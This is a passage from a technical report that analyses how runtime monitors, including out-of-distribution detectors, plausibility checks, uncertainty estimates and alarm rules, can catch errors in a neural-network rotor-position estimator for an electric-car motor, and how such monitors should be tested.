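The voltages provide some of that information, because the motor's physics ties them to the currents. Suppose that both vectors have length 1 after scaling and that the angle $\gamma$ between them varies equally to either side of zero, with an average cosine of 0.9. The squared Mahalanobis distance for all four inputs is then

$$D^2 = \frac{4\,(1 - 0.9\cos\gamma)}{1 - 0.9^2}$$

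A typical angle of $\gamma = 26°$ gives a score of 4. If the currents arrive late and $\gamma$ grows to 60°, the score rises to 11.6. The diagonal distance, which uses only the variances, stays at 4 for every angle because each signal still has its usual size (own calculations).

This difference helps indicate which formula the white paper uses for diagonal distance. In its tests with time-shifted signals, the diagonal detector flagged only about 5% of samples at the largest shift, compared with 78% for the full Mahalanobis distance. A detector based on the relationship between voltage and current should have reacted strongly, so the white paper probably uses the variance-only formula. This is still a guess, because the detectors had different thresholds.

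Using voltages also makes the detector sensitive to changes unrelated to sensor faults. Infineon notes that the inverter reproduces the commanded voltage imperfectly, particularly when a current passes through zero, and that the semiconductor properties that cause this change with age, temperature and load. If the detector uses commanded voltages, its scores may rise over the years even if all the car's sensors work.

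None of the scores above contains information about time unless the detector also receives past samples. A detector that uses one sample at a time cannot flag even a frozen reading, because the value was correct a moment ago and so lies among normal data.

A short window only slightly helps the detector distinguish a frozen signal from a slowly turning motor. Suppose the invented car's currents are sampled at 10 kHz and the detector is trained on speeds spread evenly from 1000 to 13,300 rpm. Between two samples, the current vector turns by 2.4° at the lowest speed and by 32° at the highest. For a window of two samples, the squared Mahalanobis distance is about 2 at medium speed, 8 at 1000 rpm, and 10 for two identical readings (own calculations). A threshold between 8 and 10 leaves hardly any room for noise. A plausibility check that counts how often the same reading repeats would be simpler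 and more reliable.

In MathWorks' autoregressive example, the network also receives its own previous outputs, the sine and cosine of the angle. A detector that scores these values together with the currents and voltages can flag an earlier angle that does not fit those signals. The detector must be able to represent nonlinear relationships, as KDE can, because the relationship between the angle and the signals changes with speed and torque.

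Instead of enlarging the input, a monitor can accumulate evidence over several samples. *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* describes such a method, using a learned detector. A neural network maps each input to a point, and training keeps the points for normal data close to a fixed centre. The distance from the centre measures how strange an input is. The monitor converts this distance into a p-value, the share of normal reference samples that are at least as strange, and combines $N$ p-values into

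$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N} \varepsilon\,p_k^{\,\varepsilon-1}\,d\varepsilon$$

If ten p-values are all 0.5, $M$ is about 0.2. If all ten are 0.05, it is about 2,100 (own calculations). A single p-value of 0.05 means little, since one normal sample in twenty is that strange, but ten of them together are hard to explain by chance. The method then keeps a running sum,

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + M_{t-1} - \delta)$$

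and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold. The constant $\delta$ lets the sum fall back to zero after a brief disturbance. For the motor there is one complication. Neighbouring samples at 10 kHz are almost identical, so ten strange samples in a row are much weaker evidence than ten strange samples from different moments.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

An OOD detector can work perfectly and still miss a dangerous error, because it measures whether an input is unusual, and a wrong angle is a different event. Bosco (2026), in *Uncertainty and Out of Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, lists noisy or drifted sensor data among the inputs that fail to match a network's training distribution. For the motor, some sensor errors produce such inputs and others do not:

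| Condition | Does the input look unusual? | Is the angle wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | No | No |
| All four inputs 50% too high | Yes, especially at high torque | No, if the estimator follows the motor equations |
| All four inputs one sample late, 6000 rpm, 10 kHz | No | Yes, by 3.6° at the shaft |
| One voltage reading drops to zero | Usually | Usually |

When all four inputs are 50% too high, every squared distance in the circle example grows by a factor of 2.25, but the angle can stay correct. An alarm would still be useful in this case, because the current controllers would drive the inflated readings to their targets and the motor would deliver too little torque. However, an engineer who counted the alarm as a detected position error would overestimate how well the monitor detects such errors.

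Delayed inputs are harder to detect, because at steady speed their values are identical to those of timely inputs. The monitor therefore needs their time stamps as well.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish two sources of error inside the ODD. In some regions there is too little data, and in others the network failed to learn from the data it had. In their example of a traffic-sign detector for Europe, a rare sign may appear in only a few training images, while the network may not have learned another sign because developers tuned the training for the best overall result. An input detector can in principle find the rare sign, but it will probably miss the other one because that sign looks like the training data.

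Hodge and colleagues define a covariate shift as a change in how often different inputs occur, while the relationship between an input and its correct answer stays the same. For example, a car may spend more time at high speed than the test motor did. A hot winding also changes the relationship, and an input detector can find the resulting error only if the heat produces combinations of signals that were rare in the training data.

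Dario and colleagues therefore distinguish OOD monitoring from out-of-model-scope monitoring, which uses the network's outputs or internal values to detect the network's own errors. Many of the techniques overlap with OOD detection. The main difference is the goal, which also determines how the monitor should be tested. If the purpose is to prevent wrong torque, developers have to count how many wrong angles the monitor catches, including those from familiar inputs.

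The same paper explains why vision systems depend so heavily on learned monitors. A conventional safety monitor checks rules written by experts, often using a redundant measurement, but many vision tasks have no simple alternative to a neural network. For a motor, engineers can write useful rules without training anything, because the rotor turns smoothly, its speed has known limits, and the outputs must form a valid sine and cosine.

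### Checks on the sine and cosine

Besides the usual temperature, voltage and current limits, Infineon's project considered continuous plausibility checks on position signals, speed monitoring and the comparison of redundant position sensors. Without a second sensor, plausibility checks and speed monitoring remain as simple checks for the AI position sensor.

The simplest uses the identity between sine and cosine. The monitor raises a flag if

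$$\left|\hat{s}^2 + \hat{c}^2 - 1\right| > \tau$$

which takes two multiplications. Infineon reports a mean absolute error of 0.0034 for its network. If this refers to the sine and cosine outputs, the sum of squares would typically differ from 1 by less than about 0.01, and a threshold $\tau$ of 0.05 would leave a comfortable margin (own estimate). Developers must place the check before any step that rescales the outputs to length 1, because rescaling removes the evidence.

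This simple check can also reveal uncertainty because of how the network is trained. A network trained to minimise the squared error tends to return the average of the answers that fit its inputs. If angles of 0° and 60° are equally likely for some input, the error is smallest for a vector that points to 30° and has a length of only 0.87, so the sum of squares falls to 0.75. At standstill, where every angle is equally likely, a well-trained network would return values near zero. The check is a crude measure of uncertainty, however. If the possible angles scatter by 10° (standard deviation), the sum is still 0.97, which passes the check (own calculations).

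The check misses any error that rotates the output without changing its length, such as the error caused by late inputs. If the rotor is at 30° and the network returns the sine and cosine of 50°, the sum of squares is still $0.766^2 + 0.643^2 = 1$.

An offset in one output is a less obvious problem. Ahmed (2017), in *Measurement Offset Fault Detection Logic for PMSM Position Sensor*, describes this fault in ordinary position sensors, where imperfect signal conversion can add a constant offset that significantly degrades the drive's performance and efficiency. A network could produce the same pattern. Suppose that $\hat{s}$ is always 0.1 too high. The sum of squares becomes

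$$\hat{s}^2 + \hat{c}^2 = 1.01 + 0.2\sin\theta$$

and ranges from 0.81 to 1.21. With $\tau = 0.05$, the check flags about 84% of each turn. Unfortunately, the angle error follows the opposite pattern. It is close to zero where the sum is furthest from 1, and it reaches its maximum of 5.7° where the sum is within 1% of 1 (own calculations). If the monitor rejected only the flagged samples, it would discard many of the better angles and keep the worst ones. It has to treat flags anywhere in the turn as evidence against the whole turn.

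The other check limits how far the angle may change between two samples. The rotor cannot jump, so its position after one sampling period $T_s$ is predictable from its electrical speed $\omega$:

$$\left|\operatorname{wrap}\!\left(\hat{\theta}_k - \hat{\theta}_{k-1} - \omega T_s\right)\right| > \lambda$$

The function "wrap" maps the difference to the range from −180° to 180°, so that a step from 359° to 1° counts as 2°. Two neighbouring estimates can each be wrong by up to 3° in opposite directions and still meet an electrical tolerance of ±3°, so $\lambda$ must be at least 6°.

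The speed should come from the wheel sensors, which do not depend on the network. A slow signal is good enough. If the invented car accelerates at 5 m/s² and the wheel speed is 10 ms old, the expected step is wrong by less than 0.04° (own calculation). Without a speed measurement, the limit has to allow the largest normal step of 32° at top speed, plus the 6° for the two estimates. An erroneous jump of 35° would then pass at 1000 rpm, where the rotor moves only 2.4° per sample.

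Even with a good speed signal, the check detects only changes in the error. If the estimate jumps by 40° and keeps that offset, the monitor flags one sample and accepts the following ones, so it has to store the alarm. If the estimate is constantly 20° off, the change from each sample to the next is correct and the monitor flags nothing.

A slow drift also goes undetected. An error that grows by 0.1° per sample is far below the limit, but at 10 kHz it reaches 90° after 90 ms, at which point the motor produces no torque. To detect the drift, the monitor can compare average speeds over a longer period. In a motor with four pole pairs, this drift shifts the apparent motor speed by 42 rpm (own calculations), which a comparison with the wheel speeds may reveal if the sensors are accurate enough. A constant angle error changes neither the sum of squares nor the speed, so the monitor needs an independent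 estimate of the position to detect it.

### Estimating how reliable a prediction is

Uncertainty quantification aims to attach an error estimate to each angle, for example "40°, probably within 2°". Infineon's December 2024 report describes a monitoring architecture that combines this with OOD detection. In the white paper ten months later, Scholz and colleagues recommend both but do not cover how to implement uncertainty methods. Neither document gives measured results for them, so the drawbacks below are based on how the methods work, not on tests with this motor.

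An ensemble makes the estimate more robust and can also indicate how uncertain the estimate is. Developers train the networks separately, for instance from different random starting weights. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer well. Elsewhere their answers differ, and the spread indicates the uncertainty. For angles, the monitor has to average the sines and cosines rather than the degrees, because the plain average of 359° and 1° is 180° instead of 0°. Answers of 38°, 40° and 42° from three networks have an average of 40° and a small spread. Answers of 20°, 40° and 60° have the same average but deserve much less trust because they are further apart.

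The main drawback is that five networks the size of Infineon's need 19,880 multiply-accumulate operations instead of 3,976, and five times the memory for weights. Agreement between the networks is also weak evidence against errors they share. If the inputs arrive late, for example, all five would output the same wrong angle.

A much cheaper method gives the network an additional output, a predicted variance $\sigma^2$. Training then minimises

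$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln\sigma^2$$

where $e$ is the error of the estimate. A large $\sigma^2$ makes the first term small, but the second term penalises it. For a given error, the minimum lies at $\sigma^2 = e^2$, so the network learns to predict the typical squared error for each kind of input. For Infineon's network, the extra output would add about 28 operations, or 0.7%, if its last hidden layer has 28 units.

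Predicted variance is suited to errors that appear in the training data. For example, the network can learn to predict a larger variance near the lower speed limit, where the back-EMF is weak. For unfamiliar inputs, however, the variance may be as wrong as the angle, because the same network produces both. An ensemble responds more directly to gaps in the training data, so developers sometimes combine the two methods by giving each ensemble member its own variance output.

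Neither method guarantees that its figures are right. A network may report a standard deviation of 1° when its errors are typically 2°. Conformal prediction corrects such figures with a separate set of calibration data, for which developers know the true angles from an encoder. For each of $n$ calibration samples, they divide the angle error by the predicted standard deviation:

$$r_i = \frac{\left|\operatorname{wrap}(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i)\right|}{\sigma_i}$$

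They sort these ratios and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-a) \rceil$ as the factor $q$. The interval $\hat{\theta} \pm q\,\sigma$ contains the true angle of a new sample with a probability of at least $1-a$. This holds whatever the network's weaknesses, as long as the new sample comes from the same distribution as the calibration data. With 999 samples and $a = 5\%$, for example, $q$ is the 950th smallest ratio. If $q$ is 2.4, a predicted standard deviation of 0.8° gives an interval of ±1.9°, which fits into the ±3° tolerance, while 1.5° gives ±3.6°, which exceeds it and triggers an alarm.

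The division by $\sigma_i$ is essential for monitoring. The simplest form of conformal prediction omits it and gives every estimate an interval of the same width, so a monitor based on that width would either always raise an alarm or never raise one.

At runtime, the method adds only one multiplication to the variance prediction. Collecting suitable calibration data is harder, because 999 consecutive samples at 10 kHz cover a tenth of a second at practically one speed and torque, and the guarantee would hardly apply to other operating conditions. Developers need samples from many separate runs, motors and temperatures.

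The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If the interval contains the true angle 97% of the time in ordinary driving, which makes up 95% of the data, and only 57% of the time on long climbs, which make up the rest, the overall figure is still 95%. Developers can calibrate separately for each range of speed and torque, but then they need enough data for every range. If a current sensor drifts after calibration, the new samples come from a different distribution and the guarantee no longer holds. Some versions of the method readjust the intervals during operation, but they need the true angle, which a car without a position sensor does not have.

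A monitor can also use information that never reaches the network. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines uncertainty from the network and its data with measured operating conditions. Its case study is an object detector for automated parking. Fault trees, built from possible hazards, identify the relevant conditions, such as fog or poor light. A Bayesian network, a model that links causes and effects through probabilities, then uses current measurements to estimate how likely the detector is to work correctly, with a variance.

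For the motor, the relevant measurements would be winding temperature, wheel speed and supply voltage. On a long climb, the monitor could lower its confidence in the estimate because the winding is hot, even if the currents and voltages resemble the training data and all members of an ensemble agree. To choose the probabilities, though, developers need to know how often the estimate fails at each temperature, which requires testing the network on a hot motor with an encoder attached.

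## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the detectors

An out-of-distribution detector with a low score threshold catches more faults but also flags more good samples. A flag applies to a single sample, whereas an alarm can require several flags and makes the car react.

### The test procedure

Scholz and colleagues fitted each of their four detectors to the network's training data, which they treated as normal. They then applied one type of perturbation at a time to the test data and increased its strength in steps, beyond the range the network must tolerate. For each combination of detector and perturbation, they chose a threshold that balanced false flags against detections. Finally, they compared the share of samples each detector flagged with how they wanted it to behave.

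How the detector should behave depends on how well the network tolerates the perturbation. If the angle stays within 3°, the detector should flag few samples even at full strength. Scholz and colleagues usually allow an increase of up to 10% in this case. If the network's accuracy degrades, the detector should go from flagging almost no samples to flagging almost all of them. Bias and series shift can cause excessive errors even within the required range, so the detector should start flagging these two as soon as the network violates its safety requirement.

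The table below gives their results as approximate shares of samples flagged. The first figure in each cell is the share without a perturbation, and the second is the share with the perturbation at full strength.

| Perturbation | Wanted at full strength | Mahalanobis distance | Diagonal distance | KDE | HBOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Many flags | 3% → 20% | 0% → 5% | 3% → 50% | 3% → 65% |
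| Constant fault, omission, short | Few flags | 3% → 3% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 1% → 1% |
| Gain | Few flags | 3% → 60% | 2% → 18% | 3% → 78% | 1% → 83% |
| Gaussian noise | Many flags | 0% → 90% | 0% → 42% | 1% → 95% | 0% → 100% |
| Series shift | Many flags | 3% → 78% | 0% → 5% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 65% |
| Load | Few flags up to 0.005, many above 0.01 | Under 45% → 100% | Under 35% → 100% (only above 0.03) | Under 75% → 100% | Under 90% → 100% |

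### What each detector catches

No detector works as intended in every row. The histogram-based score (HBOS) detects bias best, but it still misses about a third of the samples at full strength. The Mahalanobis distance misses four fifths of those samples, although it detects series shift best.

The 65% for HBOS under series shift is surprisingly high, because HBOS uses a separate histogram for each input and delaying a signal hardly changes how often each value occurs. The detector may have received additional inputs that combine voltage and current, but the white paper does not list the detector's inputs.

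The load row is the most worrying for everyday driving, because load changes during normal operation. Load was not among the seven perturbations in the robustness test, and the table gives no unit for it, although newton-metres would fit the loads in the earlier simulations. The detectors should flag few samples at values up to 0.005, yet HBOS flags up to 90% and even the diagonal distance flags up to 35%. A car with such a detector could therefore raise alarms whenever the driver accelerates. The training data may have contained too few different loads, in which case adding recordings would help more than changing the detector.

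The results for constant faults, omissions and short perturbations contain almost no information. These faults affected only about 1% of the test data, so catching every affected sample would have raised a detector's figure by at most one percentage point. A detector that never flagged anything would have met the requirement perfectly. Scholz and colleagues accept the missed faults because the network maintained its performance, but the performance result has the same weakness.

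### Contradictions in the assessment

Scholz and colleagues contradict themselves about gain. They first list it among the perturbations that the network tolerates, for which the detector should raise few flags, but in the next paragraph they list it among those that degrade the network, for which flags should increase. The table uses the first classification, which makes the diagonal distance the best detector with 18%. Under the second, HBOS would be the best with 83%.

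Both versions could be true at different strengths. The network passed the robustness test for gains between 0.95 and 1.05, but the detector test went beyond that range, where the estimates may have been less accurate. To check whether the flags start at the right point, developers need the share of flagged samples and the share of wrong angles at every strength, not just at full strength.

The assessment of Gaussian noise is harder to explain. Scholz and colleagues write that the diagonal distance performs best, although its detection rate of 42% is the lowest of the four. They also write that no detector fully meets the requirement, but HBOS meets it by flagging 0% of undisturbed samples and 100% at full strength. A paragraph later, they name HBOS as the better method for bias and Gaussian noise, which the figures support.

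### Choosing one threshold for unknown faults

Scholz and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each perturbation, so the Mahalanobis distance flags 3% of the undisturbed data in the bias test and 0% in the noise test. With one fixed threshold, it would flag the same share in both, because the undisturbed data should be the same in every test.

A car cannot do this because it does not know in advance which fault will occur. Using all of one detector's thresholds in parallel would not help either, because the detector would raise an alarm whenever the score exceeded the lowest threshold. HBOS would then flag at least 3% of undisturbed samples and at least 83% of samples under strong gain errors, even if the network tolerated the errors. The table therefore overstates how well a single detector would work in a car.

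In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) measured how much knowing the threat in advance matters when setting thresholds for monitors of image classifiers. They tested 24 monitors against nine threats each, including blur, unfamiliar objects and deliberate attacks. They tuned the thresholds on normal images alone, on normal images plus examples of the threat the monitor would later face, or on normal images plus examples of the other eight threats.

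The thresholds worked best when the tuning data contained the actual threat. Dang and colleagues conclude that developers cannot expect comparable results without this knowledge. Adding other threats did not reliably help, probably because they spread the scores too widely. When the threat is unknown, they recommend using only normal data and choosing the threshold with the highest value of

$$g = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

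Recall is the share of wrong predictions that the monitor rejects, and specificity is the share of correct predictions that it accepts. Developers can calculate both from normal data alone, because a network makes some mistakes there too. For the motor, they could use bench recordings in which the angle error occasionally exceeds 3°.

This measure gives recall and specificity equal weight, which may not suit a motor controller. A threshold with 90% recall and 90% specificity scores 0.90, while one with 65% recall and 99.9% specificity scores 0.81. At an assumed sampling rate of 10 kHz, the first raises 1,000 false flags a second and the second raises 10 (own calculations). Another common rule sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct predictions, which would produce 500 false flags a second at the same sampling rate.

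Combining detectors can cover more faults, but their false flags also add up. HBOS for bias and the Mahalanobis distance for series shift would together flag between 3% and 6% of undisturbed samples, depending on how much their flags overlap. In the runway-detection experiment by Dario and colleagues, three combined monitors caught about half of the images the network got wrong, but also rejected 39% of the images it had processed correctly (own calculation from their figures). They consider the resulting availability too low for a safety-critical system.

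### From flags to alarms

At 10 kHz, a false-alarm rate of 3% means 300 flags a second, so a car cannot react to each one. The simplest remedy is to require several flags in a row. Adnan, Izadi and Chen, in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, call this a delay-timer and point out that it reduces false alarms but delays detection.

Suppose that the alarm needs five consecutive flags and that the samples are independent, meaning that one flag does not make the next more likely. An hour contains 36 million samples, so the expected number of false alarms per hour is about

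$$36{,}000{,}000 \times 0.03^5 \approx 0.9$$

A car driven for an hour a day would have a false alarm almost every day. The same rule also delays genuine alarms. If the detector flags a share $p$ of the samples during a fault, the average number of samples until $r$ consecutive flags is

$$E = \frac{1-p^r}{(1-p)\,p^r}$$

With the Mahalanobis distance and a full-strength bias, $p$ is 20%. Five consecutive flags then take 3,905 samples on average, or 0.39 seconds. This delay is longer than the 10 ms that Scholz and colleagues allowed a speed deviation to last when they derived the target tolerance, and longer than the fault-tolerant time intervals of 60 and 200 ms in the Infineon and NXP concepts.

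The following table applies the rule to all four detectors (own calculations).

| Detector | Samples flagged under full-strength bias | False alarms per hour | Average time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 20% | 0.9 | 390 ms |
| Diagonal distance | 5% | Almost none | 5.6 minutes |
| KDE | 50% | 0.9 | 6.2 ms |
| HBOS | 65% | 0.9 | 2.2 ms |

A 50% detection rate is therefore much more useful than it sounds if the fault persists. The rule raises the flag rate to the fifth power, which magnifies differences between detectors. HBOS flags about three times as many samples as the Mahalanobis distance but detects the fault almost 180 times faster.

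The delay also depends on the alarm rule. A rule that requires five consecutive flags starts over after every unflagged sample, so it discards most of the evidence from a detector that flags 20% of samples. Counting flags uses more of that evidence. For example, the monitor could divide the samples into 10 ms blocks of 100 samples and raise an alarm if a block contains at least 15 flags. With 3% of samples flagged, a block contains three flags on average, and the monitor raises about 0.1 false alarms per hour. With 20% flagged, the average is 20 flags, and 92% of blocks trigger an alarm (own calculations). With the same detector and threshold, the monitor then usually detects the bias within 20 ms.

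A counter can achieve a similar effect without fixed blocks. *Hardware Fingerprinting for the ARINC 429 Avionic Bus* (2020) describes one for detecting suspicious messages on an aircraft data bus. In its model, a counter threshold of 50 reduces the probability of a false alarm during a ten-hour flight to practically zero, even if the detector wrongly flags 40% of normal messages.

A counter that rises by 1 with each flag and falls by 1 with each normal sample would not work for the motor if a fault produces flags in only 20% of samples, because the other 80% would keep lowering it. Developers would have to give flags more weight. If the counter rises by 10 for each flag, falls by 1 otherwise and never drops below zero, it detects the bias after about 8 ms on average with an alarm threshold of 100. If the samples are independent, false alarms occur at most about once every four hours (own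 calculations).

### When flags come in clusters

Neighbouring samples share almost the same temperature, load and speed, so if the detector flags one good sample, it will probably flag the next one too. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) describes a similar problem in detectors that compare measurements with predictions. Successive differences between the two are not independent, but developers often assume they are, so the false-alarm rates they calculate are consistently wrong.

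A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the detector still flags 3% of normal samples overall, but that each flag is followed by another with a probability of $c = 0.5$. Runs of at least $r$ flags then occur

$$36{,}000{,}000 \times p\,(1-c)\,c^{\,r-1}$$

times per hour. For five flags in a row, this gives about 34,000 false alarms per hour instead of 0.9. If flags during the bias fault cluster in the same way, the average detection delay falls from 390 to 16 ms.

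The next table compares four rules, with 3% of samples flagged in normal operation and 20% during the fault (own calculations).

| Alarm rule | False alarms per hour, independent samples | Time to detect bias, independent samples | False alarms per hour, clustered flags | Time to detect bias, clustered flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 flags in a row | 0.9 | 390 ms on average | 34,000 | 16 ms on average |
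| 20 flags in a row | Almost none | Centuries | 1 | 9 minutes on average |
| At least 15 flags in a block of 100 | 0.1 | Usually within 20 ms | More than 1,000 | Usually within 20 ms |
| At least 60 flags in a block of 500 | Almost none | Within 100 ms | 0.2 | Within 100 ms |

Requiring 20 consecutive flags brings clustered false alarms back to about one per hour, but the monitor then takes far too long to detect the bias. The longer block works better, although its worst-case delay of 100 ms exceeds Infineon's 60 ms interval. *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) also reports, for a different detection method, that settings adjusted for positively correlated data significantly increase the detection delay.

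Real flags may cluster differently than in this model. A constant offset can make the score rise and fall once per turn of the current vector, as in the circle example. That example has 25 samples per turn at 6000 rpm, so a flag rate of 20% could mean five consecutive flags in every turn, and the rule of five would detect the offset within about 3 ms. At 12,000 rpm, the same flag rate would produce only two or three consecutive flags per turn, and the rule would never raise an alarm.

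False flags can also come from one operating condition. Three percent of an hour is 108 seconds, which could be a single climb with a hot motor. The detector would then flag every sample for almost two minutes. The rule of five would raise only one false alarm, but no counting rule with a short window could prevent that alarm. Developers would need a better detector or training data from hot motors.

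Converting the white paper's percentages into alarms per hour therefore requires knowing the order in which the flags occurred. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* suggests simulating the system for a long time at several thresholds, recording the false-alarm rate for each, and interpolating to find the threshold for the desired rate. For the motor, developers could replay long, uninterrupted driving recordings and include the alarm rule in the calculation.

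### Counting wrong angles

The test is also limited because it counts flagged samples but not wrong angles. Suppose a bias makes 30% of the estimates wrong and HBOS flags 65% of all samples. HBOS could have flagged every wrong estimate or none of them, because the other 70% of samples are enough to account for every flag.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show in experiments on common datasets that this distinction matters in practice. Ranking monitors by how well they recognised unfamiliar inputs did not identify the one that best detected the network's errors.

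Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that take the errors into account. Dario and colleagues use a simplified version, which is easy to apply to the motor:

| Measure | Share of all samples in which | HBOS example, best case | HBOS example, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | The angle is wrong and the monitor flags it | 30% | 0% |
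| Residual hazard | The angle is wrong and the monitor does not flag it | 0% | 30% |
| Availability cost | The angle is right but the monitor flags it | 35% | 65% |

These measures still treat each sample separately, so they don't account for how long an error lasts. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) distinguishes isolated errors from persistent failures and proposes combining a check of the current sample with checks of the recent past and the predicted near future. It reports results only for the current-sample check, which was tested on photographs of car welds at Renault.

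In that test, an independent laboratory evaluated the monitor on 11,000 images. The monitor found 90% to 100% of the images with substantial blur or brightness errors, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. These figures measure how well the monitor detected degraded images, not how well it detected the network's misjudgments of the weld.

A much larger share of alarms would be false in a car, because faults are rare. If a current sensor is faulty for 0.01% of the driving time and a detector flags 90% of faulty samples and 3% of good ones, only about 0.3% of the samples it flags are actually faulty (own calculation). An assessor should therefore be wary of precision figures from test data in which faults are common.

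### What an assessor should ask for

The first figure to request is the number of false alarms per hour of normal driving, reported separately for conditions such as hard acceleration and long climbs. Developers should measure it on long, continuous recordings, using the final threshold and alarm rule. If the true rate is one false alarm per 100 hours, a 100-hour test has a 37% chance of containing none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100 hours, developers need about 300 hours without a false alarm (own calculations, assuming that alarms occur independently).

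The developers should report how often detection takes longer than its share of the fault-tolerant time interval, because the average delay doesn't show this. If an alarm requires five consecutive flags and the detector flags 20% of samples during a fault, the average delay is 0.39 seconds, but one fault in seven takes longer than 0.75 seconds to detect and one in a hundred takes longer than 1.8 seconds (own calculations for independent samples).

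An assessor also needs to know how many dangerous errors the monitor misses. For the motor, a dangerous error occurs when the angle error exceeds the target tolerance for longer than the safety goal permits. An alarm that comes too late should count as a miss. *Two Strategies in Transient Change Detection* (2021) discusses statistical tests that minimise missed detections while keeping false alarms below a fixed limit. Its examples include integrity monitoring in satellite navigation. One of the tests reduces to a moving average over a limited window, which is close to counting flags.

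All three figures must come from the same detector with the same threshold. Otherwise, developers could report few false alarms with a high threshold and short delays with a low one. The tests should also include faults that the developers did not use for tuning. They could leave out each type of perturbation in turn when choosing the threshold, then measure how well the monitor detects it. They need a motor with an encoder to count the missed errors.

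## Monitoring the motor-control unit and switching to a fallback

A monitor that receives only the network's inputs and outputs can miss a constant angle error or a series of late samples. The motor-control unit can check against more information, including the three separate phase currents, the torque command, the wheel speeds and the motor equations. Scholz and colleagues suggest "system-level sanity checks" for gain, bias and series shift, but give no rules for them. The four rules below are illustrative, with limits for the invented car from the earlier sections. Figures without a named source are this report's own calculations.

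### Adding up the phase currents

The first check flags any sample in which the three measured phase currents do not add up to roughly zero:

$$\left|i_a + i_b + i_c\right| > \tau_i$$

For the invented car, $\tau_i$ could be about 16 amperes, which allows for an offset of 3 amperes in each sensor plus noise. The check works at any speed, including standstill, but needs three real sensors. If a sensor's reading drops to zero, the check detects the fault when that phase carries more than about 16 amperes. If a sensor reads 5% too high, the error exceeds the limit only when its phase carries more than 320 amperes.

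The Clarke transform removes exactly the part of an error that appears in this sum, so the check uses information that the network never receives. For the same reason, the sum does not reliably indicate the angle error. Equal offsets in all three sensors produce a large sum but do not affect the network, while offsets of +5 and −5 amperes in two sensors cancel in the sum but still affect the network. The check also misses faults that affect all three sensors in the same way, such as a shared gain error, a shared delay or readings that all freeze at the same moment.

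### Calculating the torque from the power

Jing and colleagues compare the motor's torque with the highest torque allowed at that moment. A torque estimate based on electrical power does not need the rotor position, so an error in the network's angle does not distort it. In steady operation, the torque is approximately

$$T_{\text{est}} = \frac{\tfrac{3}{2}\left(v_\alpha i_\alpha + v_\beta i_\beta\right) - \tfrac{3}{2}R\left(i_\alpha^2 + i_\beta^2\right)}{\Omega}$$

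where $\Omega$ is the shaft speed in radians per second, taken from the wheel sensors. The monitor averages this value over at least one magnetic cycle and raises a flag if it differs too much from the command.

Dividing by speed makes the check unreliable when the car is slow. If the inverter delivers 2 volts less than commanded at a current of 240 amperes, the estimate is off by 1.4 newton-metres at 5000 rpm, 7 at 1000 rpm and 69 at 100 rpm.

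The check is also insensitive to small angle errors. With a limit of 20 newton-metres and a torque command of 100 newton-metres, it reacts only when the angle is 37° off, assuming no field weakening. It is more useful when the driver has lifted off the pedal and a field-weakening current of 200 amperes flows, because an angle error of 14° then produces 20 newton-metres of unwanted torque.

This check also misses a gain error shared by all the current sensors. If they all read 5% too high, the motor delivers almost 5% too little torque, but the high readings raise the estimate by about the same amount. A separate current sensor on the battery side of the inverter could reveal the difference.

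### Comparing the motor's speed with the wheels

The third check compares the speed calculated from successive angles with the average speed of the driven wheels times the gear ratio. It detects an angle that stops changing, changes in the wrong direction or drifts quickly. It misses a constant angle error. It also misses an error that oscillates within each magnetic cycle, because the oscillations average out.

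The monitor has to average the speed over several passes because two acceptable angle estimates can differ by 6°. That difference looks like a speed change of 250 rpm over 1 ms but only 25 rpm over 10 ms. The wheel sensors are the weak point at low speed because a sensor with 48 pulses per turn (an assumed figure) delivers a pulse only every 13 ms at 12 km/h. The limit also needs some margin because the drive shafts twist under load.

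Without wheel speeds, the monitor can only check whether the motor's acceleration is physically possible. When the tyres lose grip, the hypothetical motor could gain about 250 rpm in 10 ms (for an assumed inertia of 0.08 kg·m²). A limit that allows this acceleration also allows a sudden 66° jump in the angle. Jing and colleagues combine the rate of speed change with the direction of the torque, the direction of rotation and the position of the gear lever, which helps detect reversed torque.

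### A second estimate from the motor equations

A physics-based position observer is a conventional estimator that calculates the rotor position from the motor equations. It subtracts the resistive and inductive voltages from the supplied voltages to obtain the back-EMF:

$$e_\alpha = v_\alpha - R\,i_\alpha - L\frac{di_\alpha}{dt}, \qquad e_\beta = v_\beta - R\,i_\beta - L\frac{di_\beta}{dt}$$

For forward rotation, the angle is then

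$$\theta_{\text{obs}} = \operatorname{atan2}(-e_\alpha,\; e_\beta)$$

The monitor flags a sample if the angle estimates from the network and the observer differ by more than a limit, for example 6°. Of the four checks, only this one can directly detect a constant, moderate angle error.

Taking the rate of change of a noisy current amplifies the noise. With an assumed inductance of 0.2 millihenries and current noise with a standard deviation of 1 ampere, the estimated angle scatters by about 5.5° at 1000 rpm and 1.1° at 5000 rpm. Practical observers filter the signals, which adds a delay that the software must correct. Like the network, the observer cannot work near standstill.

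With a limit of 6°, the network can still be more than 6° from the true angle. If the observer is 3° off in the same direction, a network error of 9° can pass. When the two disagree, the comparison also does not show which one is wrong.

### What the four checks cover

The table lists these checks against the seven perturbations from the robustness test and two further faults. Its entries are this report's own analysis based on the formulas above, not test results.

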